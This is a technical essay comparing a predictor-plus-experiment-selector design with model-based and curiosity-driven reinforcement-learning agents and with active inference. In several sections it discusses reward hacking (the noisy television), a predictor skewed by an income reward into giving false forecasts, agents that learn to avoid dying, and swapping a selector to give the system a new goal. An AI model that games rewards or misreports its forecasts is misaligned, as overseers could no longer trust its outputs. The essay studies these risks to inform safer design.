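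The 2020 paper has a three-state example that we can set in a laboratory. On any day a cell culture is live, lost to bacteria or lost to acid. After a loss, the staff thaw a new flask and have a live culture the next day. The reward is 1 for each day that ends with a live culture. In two possible worlds, a live culture survives the night with probability 0.6, but bacteria cause all the losses in one world and acid causes them all in the other. Every policy has the same value in both worlds, because replacing a lost culture takes one day whatever the cause. A value-equivalent model may therefore predict acid when the real cause is bacteria. If bacterial contamination also closed the laboratory for a week, the worlds would differ in value and the model would have to distinguish them.

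Grimm and colleagues also consider a model too simple to get everything right. In the laboratory version, the incubator has two settings, and the model must give "live" and "acid" the same probability. The table shows their figures. Its last column is for an objective they do not consider.

| | Setting A: live / bacteria / acid | Setting B: live / bacteria / acid | Choice for live cultures | Choice for avoiding bacteria |
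|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real laboratory | 0.6 / 0.4 / 0.0 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | A | B |
| Model trained on observations | 0.3 / 0.4 / 0.3 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | B | B |
| Model trained on values | 0.5 / 0.0 / 0.5 | 0.4 / 0.2 / 0.4 | A | A |

Setting A actually gives a live culture on 71% of days and setting B on 63%. The model trained on observations gets the probability of bacteria right but has to split the remaining probability evenly, so a planner using it chooses B. The model trained on values comes as close as it can to the true survival rate, and a planner using it correctly chooses A. But it assigns no probability to bacteria, which ruin 40% of live cultures each night under setting A. Anyone who used that model to avoid contamination would choose the worse setting.

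Training the model on an epistemic objective in this way would leave similar gaps. Suppose a model has the plate test backwards, treating colonies as evidence of acid and a clear plate as evidence of bacteria. Every expected information gain stays the same, however many experiments the selector plans, because swapping the labels does not change how well the results separate the hypotheses. The model could score each test correctly and still lead the staff to the wrong conclusion. A laboratory that wants correct answers as well as well-chosen tests therefore needs a model that predicts the results themselves.

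### Models that learn to predict observations

Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018) divides an agent into three parts. A network called V compresses each frame of a video game into a short list of numbers, z. A second network, M, takes the current z, the player's action and a memory of earlier frames, and outputs a probability distribution over the next z. A very small controller, C, chooses the actions. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that V is trained first, then M, then C.

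V learns to reconstruct frames and M learns to predict them, so only C is trained on the reward. But for the shooting game Doom, M also predicts whether the episode is about to end, as *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) describes. The reward in that game is the time the player survives, so M comes close to predicting it.

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues developed, mix the two more. According to *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Dreamer's model compresses observations into a latent state from which it can reconstruct them, and it predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode continues. Reward can therefore influence which details the latent state keeps, although the state must also retain enough to reconstruct the image. A separate policy then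 learns from trajectories that the model generates, and this stage does not change the model. The third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in 2025 and performs well on more than 150 tasks, according to *KAN-Dreamer* (2025).

Some recent versions no longer reconstruct images. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (2026) tests one of these, R2-Dreamer, along with three other models. A model can therefore avoid using capacity on every pixel without learning everything from rewards, values and the results of its own search, as MuZero does.

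### Accurate predictions and good decisions

MuZero's loss provides a weaker guarantee than the theory of value equivalence seems to imply. Grimm and colleagues show that reducing this loss limits the error in value only for the policy that collects the training data, while the guarantee of optimal planning requires correct values for every deterministic policy. They added a loss term for policies the agent had used earlier in training, which slightly improved performance across the 57 Atari games.

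In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) trained MuZero agents on Cart Pole, where the player balances a pole, on Lunar Lander and on the Atari game Breakout. They compared the rewards that MuZero's model predicted for a policy over a limited number of steps with the rewards the policy actually earned. The model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and it was less accurate for policies that differed more from the one that had collected the data.

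MuZero plays well despite this because the search favours moves to which f already assigns high probability, and the model is more accurate for those moves. He et al. suspect that the model helps mainly by improving how the network represents values and policies, and less by finding better plans. Go is a partial exception. Schrittwieser et al. gave the trained program 10 seconds a move, about a hundred times what it had in training, and it still played as well as a search using the real rules.

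Models trained on observations have a different weakness, which Lambert and colleagues described in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020). Developers train the model to make the observed data likely but use it to earn reward, and raising the likelihood doesn't necessarily raise the reward. In setting A in the table, for example, the model trained on observations makes the data likelier than the model trained on values does, but it puts the survival rate at 0.3 instead of 0.6, so the planner wrongly chooses B. Wei, Lambert and colleagues surveyed later work in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and reported that a model's accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions. When Grimm and colleagues limited the capacity of their models in two small games, training on values gave better policies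 than training on observations, especially under the tightest limits.

This gives developers a reason to undo the separation. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) trains the model and the policy on a single objective, so that every update to either raises a lower bound on the expected reward. An engineer who cares only about performance may well prefer that, but a laboratory that relies on the predictor for other decisions would lose the independence of its forecasts.

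### Does separate training break the equivalence?

Training the predictor separately from the selector does not by itself distinguish the system from a model-based agent, because many model-based agents are trained this way too. Eysenbach and colleagues write that many methods follow the same template of fitting a model to past data and then planning with it. Schmidhuber's *On Learning to Think* (2015) traces the practice back to 1990, when he trained controllers on a predictive model whose parameters stayed fixed. The Doom player is plainly an agent, although nobody trained V to help it survive.

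Separation removes one way a goal could shape the predictions. Suppose the plate is now a poor test, with colonies appearing with probability 0.6 under bacteria and 0.4 under acid, but orders for plates bring in grant money. If the predictor reports 0.9 and 0.1 instead, the plate appears to provide 0.53 bits of information when it provides only 0.03, and the selector orders it. If developers rewarded the whole system for its income, training could strengthen that false report. If they train the predictor only on accuracy, the false report raises its loss by an average of 0.45 bits for every plate whose true cause the staff later establish. LawZero's consequence invariance is meant to exclude training signals like the reward for income.

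The difference also affects where one would look for a goal. MuZero plays Atari well even with a single simulation, when it chooses moves from f alone, so it would still be a capable player without the search. Without its selector, the laboratory's program would answer questions but order no experiments. The staff can also compare the predictor's forecasts with the plates. MuZero's hidden states have no such counterpart in the world, so an inspector could check its predicted rewards but could not get a prediction of what the board will look like.

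However, a policy's objective can influence a model without any gradient. Dreamer's policy collects the data on which its model trains, so the policy's objective determines which situations the model predicts well. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes the objectives of the model and the policy as "neither fully aligned nor fully separable". A laboratory has the same loop if it trains the predictor on the results of experiments that the selector chose. This need not bias the predictor's forecasts towards any result, but it leaves them weak for experiments that the selector did not choose. Training on a fixed dataset avoids this problem only until the laboratory adds new results.

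### Swapping the selector

The selector-swap argument is that a model trained only for accuracy can serve many planners, so replacing the selector creates a different agent without further training. Given accurate figures for the two incubator settings, a program that scores live cultures chooses A, and programs that score either the absence of bacteria or the presence of acid choose B. The change takes a line or two of code, and accuracy training doesn't prevent it, because the predictor's answers don't depend on how the program will use them. Plan2Explore, a Dreamer-type agent, relies on this when it first explores for information and later learns a task in the same model.

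Language models make it even easier to change the goal. *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) reruns WebDreamer, a program that operates a computer by predicting what each click would do. For each of three candidate actions, WebDreamer prompts a general-purpose model to simulate three futures and score each one ten times, with 1 for success, 0.5 for being on the right track and 0 otherwise. It then carries out the action with the highest average score. The original program used GPT-4o for the simulations and scores, and the rerun used Qwen3-VL-32B with the same loop. The model's instructions define success, so a user can give the program a new goal by rewriting them. The program may not pursue that goal well, since agents that already had a tutorial gained little from the simulated futures.

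MuZero's model is harder to repurpose. If a new owner reversed the sign of its values to make it lose at chess, the search would have to evaluate policies very unlike the ones that produced the model's training data, and He and colleagues found the model least reliable on such policies. But this is poor protection, since the new owner could retrain the model, and it has the drawback that the model already has an objective built into it.

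How much a swap can achieve depends on what the predictor has learned. A model trained only on plates and flasks would be of little use to a program designed to make money, because it has learned nothing about customers or banks. A Scientist AI that could answer questions about most subjects would be useful for almost any objective, and better forecasts would let somebody build a stronger agent from it. Selectors that plan many steps ahead also need a more accurate model, since small errors can add up over a sequence of predictions.

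A given selector's choices depend only on the predictions it receives. If two models assign the same probability to every experimental result, it will choose the same experiments with either one, even if developers trained one model for accuracy and the other for income. The training can change the outcome only where the predictions differ, and a search may lead to those cases. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts how the Doom controller learned to put out fireballs in a way that works only in the game as simulated by its world model, M. Where the predictions are correct, the objective and the search determine what the system does, so anyone defending the combination of predictor and selector has to show that its objective is safe to pursue.

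## Reinforcement-learning agents that are rewarded for information

Since the early 1990s, researchers have been building reinforcement-learning systems that are rewarded for learning rather than for any particular result, and they have always called them agents. The selector has the same kind of objective. A defender may argue that this objective is safe because it favours no particular result, but that doesn't show that the selector isn't an agent.

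### Early curious agents

*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) describes a controller that acts in an environment while a world model learns to predict the results. An earlier version rewarded the controller whenever the model's prediction was wrong. This reward was supposed to fade as the model improved, so that the controller would move on to something new. But in random parts of the environment the errors never fade, so the controller would keep returning to them. Schmidhuber therefore rewarded improvements in the model's reliability instead. In a simulated world with 100 states, the model's error on the predictable parts fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration.

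Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, connected the idea to experimental design. They called each pair of a state and an action an "experiment", and used Q-learning to find sequences of experiments that maximise expected information gain. Their agent counts the results of each action and estimates the probability p(s′) of each next state s′. One version of its reward is the change in these estimates:

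D = Σ |p_new(s′) − p_old(s′)|

Suppose an action has two possible results, and each has occurred five times. The eleventh trial changes their estimated probabilities from 0.5 each to 0.545 and 0.455, so the agent receives a reward of 0.09. After 100 evenly split trials, another trial gives a reward of only 0.01.

In the larger test, only one of 100 states had random transitions, so nearly all the information was there. The agent learned to go straight to that state from any other. It needed 26 million experiments to bring its model close to the true entropy of the environment, while random exploration needed 1.6 billion.

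### VIME

Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, extended this approach to simulated robots with continuous movements. Their agent's world model is a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single number. Together these distributions, q, represent the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. After each action, the agent calculates how far the new observation would move q and adds the result to the task reward r:

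r′ = r + η × KL[q_new ‖ q_old]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and η scales the reward for information relative to the reward for the task. If the distribution for one weight moves from a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 to a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8, that weight contributes 0.17 nats to the divergence. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to increase r′.

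Houthooft and colleagues tested VIME on tasks that give no reward until the agent succeeds, such as driving a car out of a valley. In three such tasks, agents that explored by adding random noise to their movements almost never reached the goal. Agents given a bonus for prediction error also did poorly, while VIME succeeded in most cases. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reports that a simpler bonus for visiting rare states later did about as well as VIME on the valley task and better on a harder one, but worse on a running task.

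VIME's total reward has no upper limit, unlike the laboratory selector's, which is limited to 1 bit, because divergences between successive beliefs add up even when a later change in belief reverses an earlier one. Houthooft and colleagues also divide each divergence by a typical recent value, so an ordinary step earns a bonus of about η even when little remains to be learned.

### MAX

VIME calculates its bonus only after the agent has observed something. Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2018), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, criticise such methods because the agent must first come across something new by chance. With their method, MAX, the agent plans ahead to reach situations it expects to learn from.

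MAX trains several models of the environment on different subsets of its data. The models tend to agree where the data settle what will happen and to disagree elsewhere. The reward for action a in state s measures this disagreement:

u(s, a) = H[average prediction] − average of H[prediction]

Shyam and colleagues prove that this equals the expected information gain if the models represent the agent's current beliefs. In the plate test, for example, two models assign colonies probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The average prediction, 0.5, has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's own prediction has an entropy of 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, equals the selector's score for the plate.

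MAX then creates a simulated environment in which a randomly chosen model supplies each next state and u is the reward. It finds a policy that earns a high total reward in the simulation, follows that policy in the real environment, and retrains the models on the results. Shyam and colleagues call MAX "a model-based RL algorithm with exploration as its objective".

The first test of MAX was a chain of 50 states, where the commands for left and right were swapped in about half the states. MAX tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two established exploration methods, Exploration Bonus DQN and Bootstrapped DQN, had covered 40% of them after 60. In a U-shaped maze, a simulated four-legged robot using MAX reached the far end in 40 episodes, when robots given bonuses after the fact were about halfway. MAX also drove a car back and forth in a valley until it had enough speed to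 reach the top, without any reward for getting there.

Shyam and colleagues acknowledge that, on the chain, MAX sometimes planned to loop between two uncertain states. It counted the full information gain for every visit, although the first visit would leave less to learn from the second. *CIG* (2026) reduces this double counting by taking the earlier steps into account when it scores each imagined step.

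### Plan2Explore

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, apply the idea to camera images. Their agent, Plan2Explore, uses Dreamer's world model. Five small networks each take one of the model's latent states and an action and predict the features of the next image. The reward is the variance of their predictions μ₁, …, μ_K around the mean μ̄:

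D = Σ (μ_k − μ̄)² / (K − 1)

Sekar and colleagues derive this as an approximation to Lindley's expected information gain. They assume every network has the same fixed amount of noise, which makes the second term in MAX's formula constant. The exploration policy trains inside the world model, as Dreamer's does, but learns to maximise the sum of future disagreement. It can therefore pass through familiar states to reach unfamiliar ones. The agent then acts in the environment and retrains the model and the networks on the new images.

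The agent explored for 3.5 million steps without a task reward. Sekar and colleagues then gave it a reward function for each of 20 movement tasks, and a second policy learned each task inside the same world model, without further interaction with the environment. The table compares the results with those of other exploration methods and of a Dreamer agent that received the task reward throughout.

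| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction-error curiosity | Random actions | One-step disagreement | Dreamer with task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | – | 695 |
| Cheetah, running | 784 | 496 | 1 | 9 | 889 |
| Hopper, hopping | 433 | 390 | 12 | 41 | 337 |
| Pendulum, swinging up | 793 | 57 | 17 | 1 | 829 |
| Finger, hard turning task | 271 | 290 | 464 | – | 436 |

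On average, Plan2Explore reached 81% of Dreamer's score, although random actions did better on a few tasks. A Dreamer agent trained only to make the cheetah run forward failed at running backward and flipping, while Plan2Explore did well at all of these. This supports the selector-swap argument, because an agent that had been rewarded only for information could run well once Sekar and colleagues changed the reward. Its world model was also more useful for new goals than one built for a single task.

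### The noisy television

Prediction error is easier to compute than information gain, and it can work surprisingly well. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents in 54 environments with prediction error as their only reward. One version scored more points than random play in 75% of the Atari games.

They then added a television to a maze with a goal in its farthest room, and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. The next picture was always unpredictable, so changing the channel kept producing prediction errors. Agents rewarded for both curiosity and reaching the goal now learned much more slowly, though some eventually reached it reliably. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a similar test, a grid in which half the cells show 200 random black or white pixels, where even a perfect model would have an error of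 about √200 × 0.5 ≈ 7.07. *BAMDP Shaping* (2024) describes watching the television as reward hacking, because the agent collects the bonus without learning anything useful.

Schmidhuber pointed out this problem in 1991. Some later researchers tried to make the agent ignore any part of the scene it could not affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) explains that this fails once the agent has a remote control for the TV.

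An agent rewarded for expected information gain avoids the trap in principle, because once it knows that the channels are random, it expects to learn nothing from the next picture. Disagreement within an ensemble also disappears, because the models all come to predict the average picture.

In practice, agents have to approximate the calculation. The models in an ensemble make different predictions about noisy outcomes until they have trained on enough of them, and MAX explored the chain more slowly when Shyam and colleagues added a state with random transitions. The number of models also matters. *An Adversarial Objective for Scalable Exploration* (2020) found that MAX outperformed a rival method when it used 16 or more models but did significantly worse with fewer.

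Even an exact calculation can reward pointless behaviour if the information is about the wrong thing. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a fair die. If the agent is rewarded for information about the current state of the world, each throw creates new uncertainty about which face is up, and looking at the die gives ln 6 ≈ 1.79 nats. The agent can repeat this forever. If it is instead rewarded for information about whether the die is fair, the gain shrinks as it learns the answer. Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, use expected free energy to argue for rewarding information about the model's parameters. The laboratory staff avoid the die problem by asking what killed a particular culture, which is a fixed fact.

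### Rewards for language models and robots

Recent work uses information rewards mostly to help with another task. *Learning to See through Action* (2026) uses a world model to guide a robot towards experiences that will improve its vision. In *Hierarchical Belief Modeling for Zero-Shot Opponent Adaptation in Partially Observable Multi-Agent Navigation* (2026), an agent playing a series of matches receives a bonus equal to the weighted drop in the entropy of its beliefs. The weights decline from match to match, so the agent explores early and later uses what it has learned.

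Developers of language-model agents also use the term "information gain", but sometimes for a different quantity. In IGPO, a 2025 method from Guoqing Wang and colleagues, a model searches over several rounds to answer a question. *A²TGPO* (2026) explains that the reward for each round before the last is the change in the probability that the model assigns to the known correct answer. If a search raises that probability from 0.3 to 0.5, for example, the reward could be 0.2. The reward for the final round is based on the answer itself.

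Unlike Lindley's measure, IGPO needs an answer key for training, and it penalises a search that makes the model less confident in the correct answer. If IGPO used logarithms of the probabilities and the model's beliefs were well calibrated, the two measures would agree on average, as in the example of the forecaster's score.

*CIGPO* (2026) gives similar rewards to agents that read evidence over several turns, but calculates them using a separate model with fixed parameters. This resembles the separation between predictor and selector, because training changes how the agent looks for evidence but not the model that measures the information.

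### How the laboratory selector differs

Replacing task reward with information gain doesn't make a system less of an agent. MAX and Plan2Explore still learn how their actions change the world and choose actions based on the reward they predict.

These agents also take actions that bring no information themselves but make it possible to get information later, such as crossing familiar states or building up a car's speed. Burda and colleagues found that curious agents learned to avoid dying in Atari games. In Breakout, losing the last life restores the original wall of bricks, which the agent already predicts well, so staying alive leads to more surprises. Their reward was prediction error, but an agent rewarded for information gain could have the same reason to avoid a restart that teaches it nothing. The same reward would favour dying if that led to an unfamiliar level, because it doesn't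 reward survival itself.

The laboratory's selector has the same kind of objective as these agents, but it chooses experiments by an analytic rule instead of a learned policy. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (2019), which took its reward from methods for choosing training examples, notes that those methods also use an analytic rule, whereas an exploring agent learns a policy. Because the selector uses a rule, its scores are always up to date and the staff can inspect them. A learned policy may continue to favour places that were informative earlier in training. Shyam and colleagues call this over-commitment, and regularly retrain MAX's policy from scratch to avoid it.

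The standard selector also considers only the next experiment, whereas Storck and colleagues' agent would cross many uninformative states to reach an informative one. Looking further ahead can make an explorer much more capable. In Sekar and colleagues' tests, the one-step version of Plan2Explore scored 9 on the cheetah's running task, against 784 for the full agent. But the one-step limit is a design choice, and Huan and Marzouk removed it in their planner for whole series of experiments.

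Finally, the exploring agents control their simulated bodies directly and may send thousands of commands before anyone checks them. The laboratory's selector can only request a test from a list, and a technician can refuse to run it. If the laboratory replaces the technician with a robot that carries out every request, this difference largely disappears.

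## Expected free energy, where learning and wanting share one formula

VIME adds an information bonus to its task reward, with a weight its designers choose. Active inference, a theory of perception and behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, combines the two in a single quantity, expected free energy. The theory starts from variational free energy, which measures how badly a system's beliefs account for what it observes. The system can lower it by revising its beliefs, as in perception and learning. Choosing an action involves observations the system hasn't made yet, so it compares plans by their expected free energy. *Active inference and learning* (Friston, FitzGerald and colleagues, 2016) describes behaviour as fulfilling optimistic predictions. In this account, the agent predicts that it will observe what it prefers, then acts to make the prediction come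 true.

### The two terms

Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, write the expected free energy for one future step as

G(π) = −E[log p̃(o)] − E[KL(Q(x | o) ‖ Q(x | π))]

In active inference, a policy π is usually a fixed sequence of actions, not a rule for responding to states. The agent's belief about the hidden state x is Q(x | π) before the observation o and Q(x | o) afterwards. Both averages run over the observations the agent predicts under π. The distribution p̃ encodes preferences by giving higher probability to observations the agent wants more. The agent favours policies with a low G.

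The first, pragmatic term is low when the agent expects to observe what it prefers. The second, epistemic term is the negative of Lindley's expected information gain, so a larger expected gain lowers G.

Gautheron, Jacoby and Harrison (2026) point out in *Active Inference with People* that you can turn any reward r into preferences by making p̃(o) proportional to exp(r(o)), and that both terms of expected free energy then have the same unit. With logarithms to base 2, that unit is the bit. Learning the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question is worth as much to the agent as getting one observation instead of another that is half as probable under p̃.

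### An agent in a maze

The standard example is a T-shaped maze. A reward is equally likely to be in the left or right arm, and a cue in a third passage shows which. The agent starts at the junction and has two moves. In *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, it must stay in an arm once it has entered. *Realising Synthetic Active Inference Agents, Part II* (2023) also makes the reward probabilistic, so the correct arm gives a reward with probability α and the wrong arm with probability 1 − α.

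Let α be 0.9, and let p̃ be 0.64 for a reward, 0.04 for a miss and 0.16 for each of the two cue signals. An agent that waits at the junction sees one of the signals at random. The table gives the scores in bits.

| Move | Pragmatic term | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| First move: wait at the junction | 2.64 | 0 | 2.64 |
| First move: enter either arm | 2.64 | 0.53 | 2.11 |
| First move: visit the cue | 2.64 | 1 | 1.64 |
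| After the cue shows "left": enter the left arm | 1.04 | 0 | 1.04 |
| After the cue shows "left": enter the right arm | 4.24 | 0 | 4.24 |
| After the cue shows "left": stay at the cue | 2.64 | 0 | 2.64 |

Entering an arm right away is equally likely to give a reward or a miss, so its pragmatic term is the average of 0.64 and 4.64. Doing so also provides as much information as the laboratory's plate test. The cue provides more information, so the agent visits it first, then enters the arm it indicates and finds the reward 90% of the time. An agent that ignores its uncertainty goes straight to an arm and, as *Making the Environment an Informative Place* notes, misses the reward half the time. In that paper's simulation, the agent stopped visiting the cue after enough trials, once it had nothing left to learn there.

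A strong preference for reward can outweigh the information from the cue. If p̃ is 0.7 for a reward and 0.1 for every other outcome, the agent prefers a miss and a cue signal equally. Entering an arm then scores 1.39 and visiting the cue scores 2.32. Lower is better, so an agent that looks one step ahead enters an arm without visiting the cue.

### When it matches reward maximisation

An agent that cares only about the reward may also visit the cue, depending on how it plans. The standard version of active inference compares fixed sequences of moves. "Cue, then left" and "cue, then right" each find the reward half the time, the same as going straight to an arm, so the detour has no advantage without the information term. A planner that lets its second move depend on the cue expects to find the reward 90% of the time, so it has reason to make the detour even without that term.

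*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) works out when active inference maximises reward. It makes preferences proportional to exp(βR), where R is the reward, and lets β grow until only the most rewarding states have any probability. The standard scheme then maximises reward when it plans one step ahead, but not always when it plans further, because it gives weight to later actions that the agent would reject once it saw what state it was in.

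*Sophisticated Inference* (2020) introduced a recursive version of expected free energy, which assumes that the agent will choose the best action after each new observation. Da Costa and colleagues prove that an agent using this version maximises reward over any finite number of steps, provided it knows the reward and how its actions change the world. It does so by solving the same Bellman equation as other model-based planners. If several actions earn equal reward, the agent chooses the one that leaves the widest spread of future states.

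### The selector as an agent without preferences

Flat preferences give each of n possible observations the same probability, 1/n. The pragmatic term is then log n whatever the agent does, so minimising expected free energy means maximising expected information gain. In the maze, flat preferences make the pragmatic term 2 bits for every move. The agent still visits the cue, which has a lower score (1) than an arm (1.47). But once it knows where the reward is, every move scores 2, and it has no reason to collect the reward.

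The laboratory's selector is this kind of agent. Da Costa and colleagues describe the same special case, in which expected free energy without the pragmatic term reduces to Lindley's measure. Removing the uncertainty terms instead reduces it to expected utility, the basis of reinforcement learning.

The word "agent" proves little here, because Friston and colleagues start from the premise that everything minimises variational free energy. Critics can argue more strongly that a small change is enough to give the selector a goal. Suppose the laboratory uses the medium in which a plate yields 0.03 bits and a look at the flask yields 0.53, but ordering a plate brings in a grant. If the selector has no preference about the grant, it chooses the flask. If somebody sets p̃ to 0.8 for a grant and 0.2 for no grant, the plate gains 2 bits from the preference, which outweighs the 0.5 bits of information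 lost, and the selector orders plates. Even a preference of 59% to 41% would be enough. The predictor, the formula and the search stay the same, although the predictor must know enough to forecast the grant.

Gautheron and colleagues made nearly this change in a working system. Their program chooses trivia questions for people in online experiments. In the first experiment, it had no preferences about the answers and chose questions to measure how much each person knew. It needed 30–40% fewer questions than a fixed design. In the second, they added a utility term so that the program would look for questions that distinguish people with a college education from those without one. It identified the best question up to three times as accurately as a fixed design. The two experiments had 200 participants in total and used the same code for the experimental platform.

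Even the first experiment had something like a preference. The program stopped when the best remaining question offered less information than a threshold ε. Gautheron and colleagues show that this is equivalent to applying a penalty of ε to each question and letting the program do nothing without a penalty. The laboratory could use the same rule to stop ordering plates. At 98.8% certainty only 0.095 bits of uncertainty remain, so a penalty of 0.1 bits per plate would end the series. The penalty makes the selector prefer fewer tests, but it doesn't favour either answer.

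Designers also have to be careful about what "no preferences" means. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) treats an agent with no stated preference about a variable as liking whatever it predicts will happen. This replaces p̃(o) in the formula with the agent's own forecast of o. G then becomes ambiguity, the average uncertainty about the observation when the hidden state is known. The plate scores 0.47 bits, while reading the label on the flask scores 0 because the label is the same whatever killed the culture. The selector would therefore read the label forever and learn nothing.

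Flat preferences about hidden states, instead of observations, cause the same problem when the experiments only measure those states and don't change them. *Reframing the Expected Free Energy* (2024) compares four formulations of the quantity, including one with preferences about states. The selector is therefore a special case of active inference only if its preferences are flat over observations.

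### The dispute over the information term

Friston, Rigoli and colleagues introduced expected free energy in 2015. They justified it by arguing that an agent that minimises free energy must also expect its future actions to minimise free energy, an argument Friston and colleagues repeated in 2016. If this is right, curiosity follows from a general principle, and designers don't need to add it as a bonus.

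Millidge and colleagues reply that expected free energy is not simply free energy in the future. When they extend variational free energy to future observations directly, they get a different quantity, the free energy of the future:

FEF(π) = E[log Q(x | o) − log p̃(o, x)]

G(π) = E[log Q(x | π) − log p̃(o, x)]

Here p̃(o, x) is a version of the agent's model biased towards what it prefers. The formulas differ only in that the first uses the belief after the observation and the second uses the belief before it. Subtracting the expected information gain from the first formula gives the second. Millidge and colleagues conclude that the information term is there "by construction", and that an agent minimising the first quantity would explore as little as possible. In the maze, adding the information gain back to G gives 2.64 for both the cue and the arms, so the cue no longer has an advantage.

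The free energy of the future is also an upper bound on expected surprise, which agents must reduce according to the theory, so lowering it limits the surprise. Expected free energy is usually a lower bound, so lowering it can leave the surprise high.

Millidge and colleagues propose a replacement, the free energy of the expected future, which measures how far the agent's predictions are from its preferences. It keeps the information gain but also rewards observations that remain unpredictable even when the hidden state is known. It would be a poor objective for the laboratory because, with flat preferences, the two rewards add up to the total uncertainty about the result, which is 1 bit for both the plate and a coin toss. The selector would score them equally and be open to the noisy-television problem. Expected free energy avoids this problem, whether or not its derivation is sound.

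Before this criticism appeared, Parr and Friston (2019), in *Generalised free energy and active inference*, had already proposed an alternative to expected free energy. Their simulated agent visits the cue first with either quantity. A more recent proposal tries to recover the information term from ordinary free energy. Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, leave the variational free energy F alone and change the agent's model. They add "epistemic priors", which make a plan more probable if, for example, its observations would teach the agent more about the model's parameters. They then prove that

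F = E[G(u)] + complexity + constant

where u is a plan and complexity is the cost of moving beliefs away from the model's original predictions.

This gives perception and planning the same objective, as Millidge and colleagues wanted, but it doesn't fully answer their criticism. Nuijten and colleagues choose the priors so that G appears in the result, and they report that the agent doesn't seek information without those priors. Designers still have to add the curiosity themselves, now through the model's priors.

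The laboratory can use expected information gain without settling this dispute, because its staff chose that objective deliberately. A greater concern is that active inference represents preferences as predictions. Nuijten and colleagues describe a known problem in which a planner that assumes it will reach its goal, and infers what must have happened, may conclude that chance events will turn out favourably whatever it does. Millidge and colleagues ask how an agent could forecast accurately if its only model were biased towards the outcomes it prefers, and they recommend keeping an accurate model alongside the biased one. A separate predictor and selector already keep forecasts apart from preferences, because any preferences belong to the selector.

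### Active inference for scientific discovery

Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, proposes a research system based loosely on these ideas. World models simulate possible experiments. Simulators and automated laboratories then carry them out, and surprising results lead to changes in the models. In the background, "proactive exploration engines" look for gaps in knowledge and propose experiments. They rank open questions by how much an answer could help achieve specified goals and by the resources it would take.

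Despite its title, the paper doesn't use the expected-free-energy formula. Its system chooses the action a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σ p(h) × E[U(o, h)]

where h is a hypothesis, o is the result of the action and U is its utility. Duraisamy doesn't specify U. If U is the logarithm of the factor by which the result raises the probability of h, V is the expected information gain. If U is the income from a discovery, the system seeks income.

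Duraisamy calls some of the components "agents" but mostly calls the whole a system, and doesn't discuss whether the whole is itself an agent. He says it could in principle run autonomously, but argues that human judgment should be a permanent part of it, mainly because experimental results are ambiguous. A synthesis may fail, for example, because the equipment is badly calibrated, the model contains an error or the reaction is chemically impossible. He also warns that such systems might optimise for discovery without regard to broader goals, and that exploration can keep using resources long after there is little left to learn. Under the usual definition, his system would count as model-based reinforcement learning with either utility.

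## Whether an objective about one's own beliefs is a goal about the world

A selector with no preference among results seeks only information about the staff's question. Its defenders argue that this objective concerns only the predictor's beliefs, so it gives no reason to prefer one state of the world over another. Critics answer that beliefs change only when instruments, samples and people produce data. Both are right, but about different variables. The selector is neutral about what killed the cultures, but it strongly prefers that the incubator work because it needs the data.

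### Why the selector cannot favour an answer

The defenders' case rests on the rule that the possible next beliefs average out to the current one, which takes two lines to prove. Take the probability of a hypothesis h after each possible result y of an experiment e, average over the results, and substitute Bayes' rule:

Σ p(y | e) × p(h | y, e) = Σ p(y | e) × p(h) × p(y | h, e) / p(y | e)

= p(h) × Σ p(y | h, e) = p(h)

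The last step holds because the probabilities of the results under h add up to 1. Philosophers of science sometimes call this property conservation of expected evidence, and mathematicians call a quantity that behaves this way a martingale. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains the intuition that if you expect more information to change your mind, you should have changed it already. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) notes that a Bayesian can still predict that its beliefs will move, but not in which direction.

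Even if a test could be expected to push the belief state towards bacteria, the selector would not score higher for favouring that hypothesis, because entropy does not depend on which hypothesis has which probability.

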